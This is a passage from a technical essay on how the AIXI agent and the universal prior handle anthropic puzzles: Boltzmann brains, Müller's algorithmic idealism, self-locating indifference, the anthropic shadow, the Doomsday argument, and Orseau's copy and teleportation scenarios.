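But you reason this way and accept at both wakings, so you win $30 at one and lose $70 at the other, for a combined loss of $40 every time. If the rooms were numbered 0 and 1 instead, the two pointers would be equally long and you would refuse the same bet.

### Infinitely many observers

The best argument for unequal weights is that infinite worlds require them. Suppose there are infinitely many Joes and each has the same probability of being you. Those probabilities add up to infinity if each is above zero and to zero otherwise, so they can never add up to 1. SIA has the further problem of becoming certain that the world is infinite as soon as an infinite world is possible.

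Carlsmith's room numbers avoid both problems. There are $2^{k-1}$ rooms whose numbers have $k$ digits, each with a weight proportional to $3^{-k}$, and

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}2^{k-1}\,3^{-k}=1.$$

Room 1 therefore gets a probability of 1/3, rooms 2 and 3 get 1/9 each, and all the rooms after the millionth together get about 0.03%. If a coin toss decides whether God makes a million Joes or infinitely many, this agent gives a probability of 49.99% to there being a million.

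A different code could make the weights fall more slowly, but they must fall eventually, since at most 100 rooms can have a probability of 1% or more. Carlsmith objects to keeping the weights equal in finite worlds and letting them vary only in infinite ones, because you then couldn't compare rooms 1 and 2 without first finding out whether the rooms ever end.

### Boltzmann brains

Unequal weights may also address the problem of Boltzmann brains, observers which form by chance fluctuations and would outnumber ordinary observers under some cosmological theories. If every observer counts equally, such a theory implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But then your memories of the evidence for the theory are probably false, so the argument undermines itself.

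AIXI reaches a different conclusion because pointing to a Boltzmann brain takes so many bits. Carlsmith compares the brain to a copy of *Hamlet* in a library of all possible books. If another copy sits on a pedestal, "the book on the pedestal" is a short pointer to it, but a pointer to the copy in the stacks needs about as many bits as the play itself.

Adding more Boltzmann brains to a larger universe doesn't help them. Suppose a random fluctuation has one chance in $2^S$ of matching your percepts. A universe with $10^{90}$ matches must contain about $2^S\times10^{90}$ fluctuations, so the coordinates of any one of them take about $S+299$ bits. The $10^{90}$ pointers together have a weight of

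$$10^{90}\times 2^{-(S+299)}\approx 2^{-S},$$

and the number of brains has cancelled out. For a lifetime of memories, $S$ would probably be in the billions. The place and time of an ordinary observer take only about 340 bits by the earlier estimate.

### Müller's theory

The physicist Markus Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, goes further and treats universal induction as the basic law of nature. His theory starts without a world and assumes only observer states. An observer's state is everything in its memory and senses at a given moment, conscious or not, written as a string of bits $x$. The chance that the next bit will be $b$ is

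$$P(b\mid x)=\frac{P(xb)}{P(x)},$$

where $P$ is the universal prior with Solomonoff normalisation. Müller means these as objective chances, not as anybody's beliefs. In his example, an insect crawling across the edge of a table has a large chance of falling, even if it is too simple to have beliefs about it.

He then derives the appearance of an external world. Let $\mu$ be any computable probability law, and let $K(\mu)$ be the number of bits needed to specify it. Müller proves that with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the observer's chances will agree with $\mu$ in the long run. Such a law could consist of a universe's physics and a rule for reading one inhabitant's state from that universe, and this rule is effectively a pointer. So observers will tend to seem to be in a simple world with probabilistic laws. Müller doesn't know whether the observer's chances are certain to agree with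 some law of this kind. His theory also assumes that observers never forget anything, which he regards as a deficiency.

To address Boltzmann brains, Müller imagines a universe with one ordinary Bob on a planet and $10^{90}$ fluctuations in exactly Bob's state $x$. In his theory an observer is just its state, so asking which of them Bob is has no meaning. Bob can still ask whether his next experience will be ordinary or will be that of a brain surrounded by chaos. Naive counting puts the odds at $10^{90}$ to 1 in favour of chaos. Müller instead compares rules for reading Bob's states from the universe.

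| Rule | Length of the rule | Chance that it produces $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Bob on his planet | Fairly short | Much higher than by random search |
| Search at random and follow any observer state that turns up | Fairly short | Extremely small |
| Search for a fluctuation in exactly state $x$ | At least about $K(x)$ bits | Certain |

Each rule influences Bob's future in proportion to its weight times the chance in the last column. Müller concludes that the first rule dominates, so Bob should expect his life to continue as normal. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) calls this "planetary business as usual" and says it doesn't depend on how many Boltzmann brains there are.

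The margin is probably smaller than the table suggests. A program could let ordinary physics produce Bob's history up to the present and then jump to a fluctuation that matches it. It needs only an instruction to jump and the time of the jump, because it has just printed $x$ and doesn't need a separate description of it. Solomonoff induction always gives such breaks some probability. Müller notes that after $n$ ones in a row, the probability that the next bit is a zero is on the order of $1/n$ for most $n$. Bob's chance of sudden chaos should therefore be small but not astronomically small. It would be much the same in a universe without any Boltzmann brains, so Müller is still right that their number doesn't matter.

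In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external world, debates Müller's theory with him and asks what its probabilities are probabilities of. Suppose surgeons separate the halves of a patient's brain and each half lives on in a new body. Müller's theory gives the patient a chance of about 1/2 of becoming each survivor. If a self moves into one of the bodies, the other seems to have nobody in it. If there are only states and no selves, it is unclear what undergoes the transition. Müller replies that both survivors are equally conscious and that the theory needs no selves. In his view, the probabilities describe what the patient should expect, and he points out that physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory without agreeing on what they mean.

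McQueen's other objection is that if the insect's state contains signs of the table's edge that the insect hasn't noticed, a Boltzmann brain's state should contain signs of the heat around it. The brain's destruction would then be predictable, and the theory should give it a high probability. Müller answers that the parts of a highly disordered system are almost uncorrelated, so for nearly all the fluctuations that match $x$, $x$ contains no information about the surroundings. This seems right for a brain that exactly matches an ordinary observer. McQueen could still say that people don't know their full state, so they can't rule out that it contains signs of heat. That doubt doesn't arise for AIXI, which has a complete record of its percepts and conditions on nothing else.

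*Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) is more cautious. It grants that, on Müller's theory, an agent shouldn't bet on a Boltzmann brain's future merely because there are so many Boltzmann brains. But it describes the claim that the theory has eliminated the problem for cosmology as a whole as too strong.

### Thick and thin computers

Carlsmith objects mainly that unequal weights don't correspond to any difference between the observers. The million Joes are equally real and physically identical, and he sees no reason why one of them should expect to have a small number on his door. He calls the effect "soul magnetism", as though some Joes attracted souls more strongly than others. The weighting would also make you more likely to be unusually tall or to be standing next to a large sign, and people who run simulations could exploit it.

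Christiano argues that some identical observers should get more weight than others. He imagines a simulated person running on a computer two atoms thick. Splitting the computer down the middle gives two working computers, each a single atom thick. If every computer counts once, the split doubles the person's weight, but it is unclear when the doubling happens. The layers may be able to run independently before they separate. They might also separate but keep checking that they agree, and destroy themselves if they don't.

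UDASSA doesn't require identifying this moment. The person on the thick computer has two equally short pointers, one to each layer, so the thick computer has twice the weight of a thin one. After the split, each thin computer has one pointer, and the total weight is unchanged.

Dai replied with a thought experiment in which you learn that you are living on the thick computer and must choose between being moved to a thin one and a coin toss that shuts you down if it lands tails. Both options halve your expected weight, but most people would surely prefer the thin computer to the coin toss, since they wouldn't notice any difference. Carlsmith adds that Christiano's argument assumes there must be an exact moment when one person becomes two, while many philosophers accept that the moment can be vague.

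Another reader pointed out that Christiano's result depends on the type of pointer. Suppose the thick computer will lose a layer if a coin lands heads and stay intact if it lands tails. If pointers specify atoms by their coordinates, one pointer survives after heads and two after tails, so the simulated person should expect tails at odds of 2 to 1. A pointer could instead locate the computer once and then follow the computation. Losing a layer would hardly affect this type of pointer, so the odds would stay even. Whether the thickness of a wire changes AIXI's prediction about a fair coin therefore depends on which type of pointer is shorter.

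### Which pointer is the shortest?

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can answer that question in a realistic case. He imagines ten identical people in a row of rooms. The rooms are numbered with the first ten primes from left to right, and the people's hats get larger from right to left. A pigeon sits on every second hat, singing a Britney Spears song, and the songs get less popular along the row. SSA and SIA both give each person a probability of 10%. To get AIXI's answer, we would have to know whether the shortest pointer uses the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of. A pointer to the smallest prime favours the person on the far left, while one to the smallest hat favours the person on the far right.

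No algorithm can settle the matter in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. The answer also depends on the choice of universal machine, since for any room in the row, some universal machine has a very short code for it. Carlsmith concludes that we are close to clueless about what the universal prior implies for anthropic puzzles. He is open to Solomonoff induction as an ideal of reasoning, but doubts that it helps much with anthropics. Christiano acknowledges serious shortcomings in UDASSA, but called it the only framework he would feel comfortable using for a real decision.

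One response is to give each of the ten people a probability of 10%, since we can't tell which of them has the shortest pointer. This restores a sensible answer but doesn't use the universal prior. It also fails for infinitely many people, who can't all have equal probabilities.

These are problems for people who want to use AIXI as a guide. Once someone has chosen the machine, every pointer has a definite length, so AIXI itself has a definite probability for each room. But the choice of machine was arbitrary, and no percept can correct it as long as the observers' percepts remain the same.

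Müller deals with the choice of machine by counting a statement as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. The 27 to 1 ratio between rooms 1 and 10 doesn't qualify, since another machine would reverse it. By his account, the conclusion about Boltzmann brains does, for observers with enough memories. The theory therefore often can't provide a number, and he accepts that nature may not contain enough structure to determine one. AIXI can't use this approach, because it needs actual probabilities to choose an action.

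### The case for equal weights

The cosmologist Alan Guth and two colleagues defend the opposite rule. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, call it the principle of self-locating indifference. It applies to observer-instants, meaning observers at a particular time, and to their subjective states, which consist of everything they believe about themselves and their surroundings. You should make predictions as if you were a random choice from all the observer-instants that share your subjective state, across all the universes that a theory allows. If universe $U$ has probability $P(U)$ and contains $n(U)$ such observer-instants, and a claim is true of $n_{\text{true}}(U)$ of them, then

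$$P(\text{claim})=\frac{\sum_U P(U)\,n_{\text{true}}(U)}{\sum_U P(U)\,n(U)}.$$

In their example, a theory gives universe 1 a probability of 1/3 and universe 2 a probability of 2/3. Universe 1 contains one observer in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. Universe 2 contains two, of whom one will have a heart attack. Your risk is

$$\frac{\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot1}{\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot2}=\frac35.$$

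If the two universes keep their resulting probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5, but universe 2's share is divided 3 to 1 between its observers, as Carlsmith's machine would do for rooms 1 and 2, your risk of a heart attack depends on who has the shorter pointer. It is 80% if the unlucky observer does and 40% if the lucky one does, so an arbitrary difference in pointer length can double your risk.

The rule compares you only with observers who share your beliefs, so it avoids a familiar objection to random sampling. The physicist Sean Carroll imagined a theory on which ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. If you were a random choice from all observers, being human would count heavily against the theory, which seems absurd. *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* replies that the theory places the lizards at a star we have already identified as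 far away from us, so it never implied that we would probably be lizards. The rule of Azhar and colleagues leaves the lizards out of the comparison, because no lizard believes it is a human on Earth.

Azhar and colleagues argue for equal weights by counting how many observers would be right. At a conference, 80% of the people have white hats and 20% have black ones. Everyone must bet on the colour of their own hat without seeing it. If they all consider themselves typical and bet on white, 80% win, while only about half would win by guessing at random. More generally, Azhar and colleagues show that their rule maximises the expected fraction of observers who draw correct conclusions from their data.

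The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki had called this kind of reasoning a "selection fallacy", since nothing selected us at random. Azhar and colleagues answer with five clones in rooms 1 to 5, numbered in the order of their creation. A random process also gives each clone a second number from 1 to 5. Each clone can bet on each of his two numbers, losing $1 if he is wrong and winning $10 if he is right. The experiment is then repeated 100 times, with every clone cloned again. Of the $5^{100}$ clones at the end, 99.77% have made money on their creation numbers, and exactly the same share on their random numbers. Clones who weren't told which number was which could not work it out from the results.

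An agent using Carlsmith's room numbers would weight the rooms in the ratio 9 : 3 : 3 : 1 : 1, which gives room 5 a probability of 1/17. It would expect to lose 35 cents on average by betting on creation number 5, but to gain $1.20 from the same bet on random number 5, so it would accept only the second bet. A pointer that used the random number instead would reverse these preferences.

Repeating the experiment would largely remove AIXI's bias if the clones remember their results. After 100 rounds, a typical clone has had each creation number about 20 times. That record is about $2^{50}$ times as probable under equal odds as under the ratio 9 : 3 : 3 : 1 : 1. AIXI's mixture includes short programs that choose each room with equal odds, so in a typical clone's position it would soon assign the rooms about equal probability. In a single experiment, it has no such record and must rely on its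 prior.

Hartle and Srednicki propose that scientists should test a theory together with an assumed set of probabilities for being at each place where their data occur. Azhar and colleagues object that this could protect almost any theory from refutation, since one can always assume that one is among the rare observers who see data that are improbable under the theory. AIXI's pointer weights are also such a set of probabilities, but the choice of machine fixes them before any data arrive, and unusual observers usually need long pointers, though some have short ones. Suppose a million people each toss a coin 20 times and one gets 20 heads. If a program can specify "the one with all heads" in 10 bits, while choosing from a list takes 20, she gets about a thousand times the weight of anybody else.

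For finite groups of identical observers, the case for equal weights seems stronger. Betting with equal weights gives better results for the observers as a whole, and nobody has explained why the observers favoured by unequal weights should be special. But Azhar and colleagues set aside infinite universes, where counting gives no definite fractions until cosmologists agree on how to compare infinite numbers of observers. Unequal weights give an answer there, although it depends on the machine.

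The two approaches also differ on which cosmological theories to reject. Azhar and colleagues argue against any theory that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains. Müller holds that cosmologists can't use the number of Boltzmann brains to rule out a theory, because that number has no effect on what anyone should expect to see. Like Müller, AIXI wouldn't reject a theory for this reason, and would keep it if it provided the shortest program for AIXI's percepts.

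## Survival, fine-tuning and other selection effects in the evidence

Bostrom's example of a fishing net that catches only fish 20 cm or longer is a simple test of how AIXI handles biased evidence. AIXI has no special rule for selection effects, but its programs have to output the catch the agent sees, and the ones that do this well will include a model of the net.

Suppose that half the fish in a lake are short under one hypothesis and none are under another. The agent sees a catch of ten fish, all long. If the net is fine enough to hold every fish, the probability of this catch is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1,024, under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. If the net is coarse, the probability is 1 under both, because short fish escape. An agent that knows the net is coarse therefore learns nothing about the lake. If it doesn't know which net was used and gives each combination of lake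 and net a prior of 1/4, the catch nearly eliminates the combination of short fish and a fine net. The other three each end up with a probability of about 1/3, so the probability that the lake has no short fish rises from 1/2 to about 2/3.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) considers a version of the story in which the maker designed the net to catch every fish in that particular pond. The net's large holes are then themselves evidence that the pond has no small fish. The net could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that fact alone doesn't determine what to conclude. AIXI can handle both versions because it calculates the probability of its whole history, including whatever it has learned about the net.

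Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that statisticians already have the tools for such cases and that observers don't need a principle of their own. In one of his examples, the gaps between buses last 8 or 16 minutes with equal probability. A passenger who turns up at random is twice as likely to arrive during a long gap, so the average wait is

$$\tfrac13\cdot 4+\tfrac23\cdot 8=6\tfrac23\ \text{minutes},$$

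not the 6 minutes that half the average gap would suggest. A program that simulates the buses and picks an arrival time at random gets this right automatically. Burock thinks that anthropic puzzles are hard because they don't specify how the selection happens, and that puzzles about coloured balls are just as hard when they leave this out. An AIXI program that simulates a world can't leave it out, because its pointer does the selecting.

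### Worlds with nobody in them

The same reasoning applies to selection effects on the agent's own existence. If a simulated world contains no observers or sensors, a program has no simple way to read the agent's percepts from it. The program could still extract them from the cracks in a rock, but the instructions for doing so would be about as long as the percepts themselves, so such worlds lose nearly all their weight once the agent has a rich history.

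*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that our existence can be evidence, since it clearly supports the hypothesis that no asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. The paper rejects the opposing argument that our existence can't be evidence for anything because we already know that we exist and must therefore give our existence a probability of 1 under every hypothesis. AIXI avoids this problem because it fixes its prior before its first percept and calculates the probability of everything after that.

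How much the agent learns from its existence depends on the type of pointer. Brewer and colleagues consider a universe with a million sites where observers could arise, each with the same chance $\theta$. Their rule weights each value of $\theta$ by the probability that at least one site has observers:

$$1-(1-\theta)^{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

This probability is almost exactly 1 whether $\theta$ is one in ten or one in a thousand, so finding oneself alive favours neither value. If $\theta$ is one in a billion, it is only about 0.001. AIXI gets the same results if its pointers pick from a list of observers. If they use coordinates, the weight is proportional to $\theta$, so finding oneself alive favours one in ten over one in a thousand by 100 to 1.

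The type of pointer also affects what the agent can learn from the early start of life on Earth, about 0.5 billion years after the planet formed. Brewer and colleagues discuss a formula that allows for the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet where life has already begun. If life starts at a rate of $\lambda$ per billion years, the likelihood is

$$\frac{\lambda e^{-0.5\lambda}}{1-e^{-4.5\lambda}}.$$

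The numerator is the ordinary likelihood of a start at 0.5 billion years, and the denominator is the chance that life has begun by now, 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. The evidence favours a rate of 2 over a rate of 0.001 by about 740 to 1 without the denominator, but by only 3.3 to 1 with it, so life could still be very rare. An AIXI that uses coordinates would get the larger ratio, while one that picks from a list of inhabited planets would get the smaller, because a low rate also shortens the list.

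### Fine-tuning and the embedded prior

Current theories don't determine the values of physical constants such as the mass of the electron, and some physicists think that slightly different values would have ruled out life. Bostrom explains how a selection effect could account for this apparent fine-tuning. If there are many universes or regions with different constants, observers will exist only in those that permit life, so they shouldn't be surprised to find life-permitting constants. Physicists disagree about whether the constants need explaining. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 26% of respondents called them brute facts, 20% chose anthropic selection in a multiverse, 16% chose a principle that sets their values and 9% chose an intelligent designer.

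Some critics of AIXI propose an alternative called the embedded prior. It treats the entire world, including the agent, as a program and gives shorter programs more weight. It then conditions on the world being complicated enough to contain observers. This prior has no pointer, so it needs another rule to determine which observer the agent is. Suppose we add SSA, with all the world's observers as the reference class.

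The two priors can give very different answers about fine-tuning. Suppose it takes 100 bits to write out the constants, and that $2^{60}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible settings permit life. A program for a single universe must include all 100 bits. A program for a multiverse that tries every setting doesn't need any of them, but only one in $2^{60}$ of its inhabited universes has our constants. If all inhabited universes have similar populations, the embedded prior favours the multiverse by

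$$\frac{2^{-60}}{2^{-100}}=2^{40},$$

or about a trillion to 1.

An AIXI program also has to specify which universe in the multiverse is ours. Writing out the constants to do this takes 100 bits, which cancels the saving. Picking from a list of inhabited universes instead takes 60 bits, plus the bits needed to define "inhabited". The multiverse is favored by about a thousand to 1 if that definition takes 30 bits, but the advantage disappears if it takes much more than 40. The embedded prior conditions on observers without adding their definition to the length of any program.

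Even the thousand-to-1 advantage does not amount to a clear preference for many universes. A program could use the same search to find a setting that permits life, with only the universe it finds counted as real. This program would be about as long as the many-universe one and print the same percepts, so AIXI cannot distinguish between them.

*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) uses a method from cosmology that weights each kind of universe by its frequency and by the number of observers in it. AIXI would weight universes the same way if its pointers picked from a single list of all observers in the multiverse. If they instead picked an inhabited universe first and then an observer in it, a universe would get no extra weight for having more observers.

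The priors also differ on how complicated the laws of physics should be. The embedded prior favours the simplest worlds that contain observers, and even those may need long programs. AIXI's prior favours the simplest streams of percepts, such as endless zeros, so before its first percept AIXI expects something much duller than our world. By Hutter's estimate, describing known physics takes at least 16,000 bits. Supporters of the embedded prior count this complexity as evidence against AIXI's prior, along with two apparent coincidences: the laws of physics don't favour anyone's point of view, and a person who studies the world finds a brain in it that seems to contain a copy of her own mind. AIXI's prior doesn't require the place where a program reads the percepts to contain anything that thinks.

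These are good reasons to doubt that AIXI's prior explains why people have the experiences they do, but they matter less for its predictions. Once the agent has a rich history, only worlds that account for it keep much weight, and the remaining differences come from the pointers. The early disadvantage is also limited, since by the usual bound a 16,000-bit hypothesis leads to a total prediction shortfall of at most about 11,000, however long the agent runs.

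### Surviving a risk

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) work out what follows if the semimeasure loss is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

On this interpretation, survival is evidence. Suppose one hypothesis gives the agent a 1% risk of death each year and another gives it a 50% risk. After ten years, the agent's survival favours the first by

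$$\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.5^{10}}\approx\frac{0.904}{0.000977}\approx 926\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

If the hypotheses started out equally likely, the agent is now 99.9% confident in the lower risk. If the program for the higher risk were ten bits shorter, that hypothesis would have started with an advantage of 1,024 to 1, and the odds would now be about even.

The agent's survival is evidence that its risk is low, even though the sample can look biased because the agent could never have observed its own death. Suppose 1,000 agents face each level of risk. After ten years, about 904 agents with the lower risk and about one with the higher risk are still alive. If all the survivors conclude that their risk is low, about 904 out of 905 are right.

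Martin and colleagues show that the agent can still become overconfident. Any risky environment has a safe twin in which the agent always survives, and what it sees has the same probabilities as in the risky environment conditional on survival. Each time the agent survives a risk, the twin gains weight relative to the true environment. Only death could favour the true environment, and the agent can't learn from that. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

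Agents rarely survive long enough to be badly misled in this way. The twin gains a factor of a million only if the agent survives a series of risks that it had a one in a million chance of surviving.

The safe twin could have the same physics as the risky world. A program could simulate a world where half of all agents die each year, and output the percepts of one agent that happens to survive every time. An agent that believed this program would expect others to keep dying while it lived on, and seeing them die would not refute this. A reader of akarlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) compared a similar belief about civilisation to thinking that a God-given power of the soul protects us from extinction.

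AIXI can, however, keep believing in dangers it avoids. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so the true environment and an otherwise identical one where jumping is safe predict the same percepts, and their relative weights never change. AIXI can therefore expect to live forever while believing that a jump would kill it.

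How the agent responds to a risk of death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative, because death counts as a reward of zero. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative. They also prove that it will choose certain death whenever it can if its rewards are always negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore change this agent's behaviour, although it would make no difference in most reinforcement learning.

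### If the percepts can never end

These results assume that a hypothesis can let the percepts end. The various ways of removing this possibility have different effects. The table shows the results for the 1% and 50% hypotheses after ten years, starting from equal priors.

| Treatment of death | Odds of 1% against 50% | Predicted risk of death next year |
|---|---|---|
| The percepts end | 926 to 1 | 1.05% |
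| The screen stays dark, with zero reward | 926 to 1 | 1.05% |
| Rescale only the mixture's predictions | 926 to 1 | 0 |
| Rescale each hypothesis | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Martin and colleagues prove that each policy's value stays the same if a permanently dark screen replaces the end of the percepts. Under Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the mixture's predictions, survival still shifts weight towards the 1% hypothesis, but the agent ignores the remaining risk when it predicts its next percept. If we instead rescale each hypothesis separately, survival has probability 1 under all of them, so it is no longer evidence for any of them.

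Ignoring the risk that the interaction will end can change the agent's actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent without rescaling prefers a safe action with a reward of 1 to a risky action with a reward of 2 that ends the interaction half the time. Rescaling raises the value of always choosing the risky action from 2/3 to 2, so the agent chooses it every time.

If the missing probability instead represents ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter let the agent consider every way to distribute it among the possible futures and plan for the worst one. If all rewards are non-negative and zero is one of them, this gives the same values as treating the missing probability as death. But in their example the lowest reward is 1, so the risky action has a value of 4/3 and the agent again takes the risk.

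### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we systematically underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. We rely on the geological record, and no one is around to study a record that includes a fatal catastrophe. Let $P$ be the chance of an eruption in a given period and $Q$ the chance that humans survive one. Given that humans exist now, the probability that an eruption occurred is

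$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If $P$ is 1/2 and $Q$ is 1/10, the chance estimated from the record is 1/11, and the true chance is 5.5 times that. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. They conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed us. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had already made a similar argument about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* and proposed a way to estimate the risk without this bias.

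Thomas replies that the argument ignores part of the evidence. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which was not fatal. We can compare an eruption rate of 1/2 with a rate of 1/11, keeping $Q$ at 1/10.

| Evidence | Rate it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| Only one eruption, given that none was fatal | 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
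| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument focuses on the second row, but survival is much stronger evidence for the lower rate. The combined odds are exactly the same as for a coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses, because the chance of surviving the one eruption is the same under both rates and cancels out.

Thomas applies this to other researchers' estimate of the natural extinction risk for humans. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which favours a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million over a risk of 1 in 14,000 by about a million to 1. They worried that this was misleading, because observers may need a long time to evolve and so would always find a long past. Thomas answers that if observers do need that long, our existence implies that our ancestors survived all that time, which is good evidence that the risk is low.

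In a forum discussion also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked how this reply fits with the fact that we live on a habitable planet when perhaps 99.9% of planets are uninhabitable. Living on one doesn't seem to show that most planets are habitable. This case may differ from that of fatal eruptions because there are so many planets. Observers will probably arise somewhere even if habitable planets are rare, but if Earth were the only planet, a high rate of fatal eruptions would probably leave no observers.

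If there are many planets like Earth, AIXI's answer depends on the pointer. If the pointer uses coordinates, a high eruption rate leaves fewer planets where a program can read the percepts, so AIXI still favors the lower rate by 72 to 1. But the pointer could instead select from a list of Earth-like planets that still have inhabitants. Planets that suffered a fatal eruption aren't on that list, so the anthropic shadow is real for this version of AIXI. It loses the evidence in the table's first row and favors the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.

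Thomas gives an example that counts against using the list of surviving planets. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history, and she could have seen a fatal eruption there, so survival on Earth is clearly evidence for her about the eruption rate. The only relevant difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, which Thomas argues has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. Yet an AIXI in Jack's place that used the list would disagree with one in Jill's place about the eruption rate, for the same reason that Beauty and the Prince disagreed about the coin. The anthropic shadow therefore seems to come from an unfortunate choice of list, rather than from a bias that every survivor should correct.

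### The Doomsday argument

About 50 billion people have been born so far. The Doomsday argument assumes that you are equally likely to be any human who ever lives. Your birth rank is then a thousand times more probable if there will be 200 billion people in total than if there will be 200 trillion, which favours a shorter future by the same factor. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of the argument and concludes that the risk of a global catastrophe is more than 0.2% a year.

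The same reasoning applies to an AIXI program that simulates all of human history, lists everyone and picks one person. Specifying that person takes about 37.5 bits if the list has 200 billion people and 47.5 bits if it has 200 trillion, and the ten extra bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of about a thousand. If the program instead locates the person by coordinates, the number of future people makes no difference.

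A program can also count forward from the first human to person number 50 billion. An efficient code for that number takes about 46 bits, however many people are born later. If the instruction to count forward is otherwise no longer than the one for picking from the full list, the Doomsday argument can give odds of at most about 350 to 1 in favour of a total of 200 billion people, even against an infinite future.

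A factor of a thousand is also small compared with the evidence AIXI could gather. It would learn as much as possible from its percepts about asteroids, diseases and wars, and this evidence should soon matter more than its birth rank. Brewer and colleagues make a related point about the last person alive. The Doomsday argument implies that she should suspect few people lived before her. But she would probably know a great deal about the past, and being last would be weak evidence by comparison.

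Some people also expect the Doomsday argument to have little effect because AIXI's reference class often contains only the agent itself. This reason is weaker, because a pointer's list can still include people with different percepts.

Detailed evidence can outweigh the argument only if it distinguishes a short future from a long one. Finding an asteroid on a collision course would do so. But if two hypotheses predict the same percepts until the year 3000, and humanity then dies out under only one of them, nothing AIXI sees before then can change their relative odds. Any difference in the length of their pointers will still affect AIXI's forecast for the year 3000.

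## Copying, memory loss and bets

AIXI's beliefs about its location matter in practice only if they affect its actions, which also depend on what it values. The definition of AIXI normally specifies what it values. The agent keeps a perfect record of its history and maximises the reward that arrives on its own channel. But if engineers copy the agent or erase part of its record, the definition doesn't determine which later rewards count as its own. Someone has to add a rule for this, and two agents with the same beliefs but different rules can make opposite choices.

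### Whose rewards count?

*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) extends AIXI to worlds where agents can be copied. The world has numbered slots, and each can hold one agent, much as a robot's computer holds a program. In each cycle, every agent acts, the environment copies some agents into other slots and deletes others, and the remaining agents receive observations. Agents can't see their slot numbers or the copying. Orseau assumes that agents don't interact, because how several AIXIs would affect one another was still an open problem.

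A single agent plans for its own future observations, which are unambiguous. Once the agent has copies, its future observations can be defined in many ways. It could count the observations of all its copies, of only the first copy, or of only the copy that fares worst. Orseau concentrates on two kinds of agent.

A copy-centred agent gives equal weight to all its immediate copies. If the environment makes $n$ of them, the value of an action is

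$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i+\gamma V_i\big),$$

where $r_i$ is the next reward of copy $i$, $V_i$ is the value of that copy's later future, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each cycle of delay shrinks a reward. Orseau takes an average because a total could be infinite if the copies multiplied faster than the discount shrank their rewards. A slot-centred agent counts only the reward that arrives in one particular slot, like a person who cares about the balance of a single bank account.

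In a companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau offers these agents two kinds of teleportation. In the simpler kind, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of $R'$, or have the environment move it to a new slot for a reward of $R$. In the other, the environment first copies the agent. The new copy gets $R$, while the original gets nothing and disappears one cycle later.

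| Agent | Simple move | Copy, then delete the original |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred, knows the rules | Accepts if $R>R'$ | Accepts if $R>R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ |
| Slot-centred, knows the rules | Refuses | Refuses |
| AIXI, after enough experience | Accepts if $R>R'$ | Accepts if $R>R'$ |

The copy-centred agent needs a higher reward to accept because each time it does, it gives half the weight to the original, which survives for only one more cycle and adds nothing to the agent's value. If the agent always accepts, its value satisfies $V=\tfrac12(R+\gamma V)+\tfrac12\cdot 0$, so $V=R/(2-\gamma)$. If it never accepts, its value is $R'/(1-\gamma)$. Accepting is therefore better only if $R$ is more than 11 times $R'$ when $\gamma=0.9$, or more than 101 times $R'$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

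AIXI demands no such premium because it never expects to be the original. Whenever it considers the offer, it has survived every earlier copying and collected the reward, so its record contains only successes. At each copying, one of its two successors finds that it is the original after all, but that successor soon disappears, so no surviving record includes the mistake.

Orseau's example of the red and blue rooms shows how strong this effect can be. Every night a machine duplicates you in your sleep. The left copy wakes in a blue room and, under the deal on offer, gets $100,000. The right copy goes to a red room and dies painlessly. After each of the past 1,000 duplications, you have woken in the blue room. AIXI's mixture includes programs whose pointer picks a copy at random, but each morning in the blue room halves their weight relative to a program that always follows the copy in the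 blue room. After 1,000 nights, their relative weight has fallen by a factor of $2^{1000}$.

Then someone tells you that tomorrow the left copy will go to the red room. "Follow the left copy" and "follow the copy in the blue room" fit your record equally well, but the first predicts death and the second predicts another good morning. As in the earlier puzzles, AIXI's odds between them come from the lengths of the two programs, but now it may seem to AIXI that its survival depends on those lengths.

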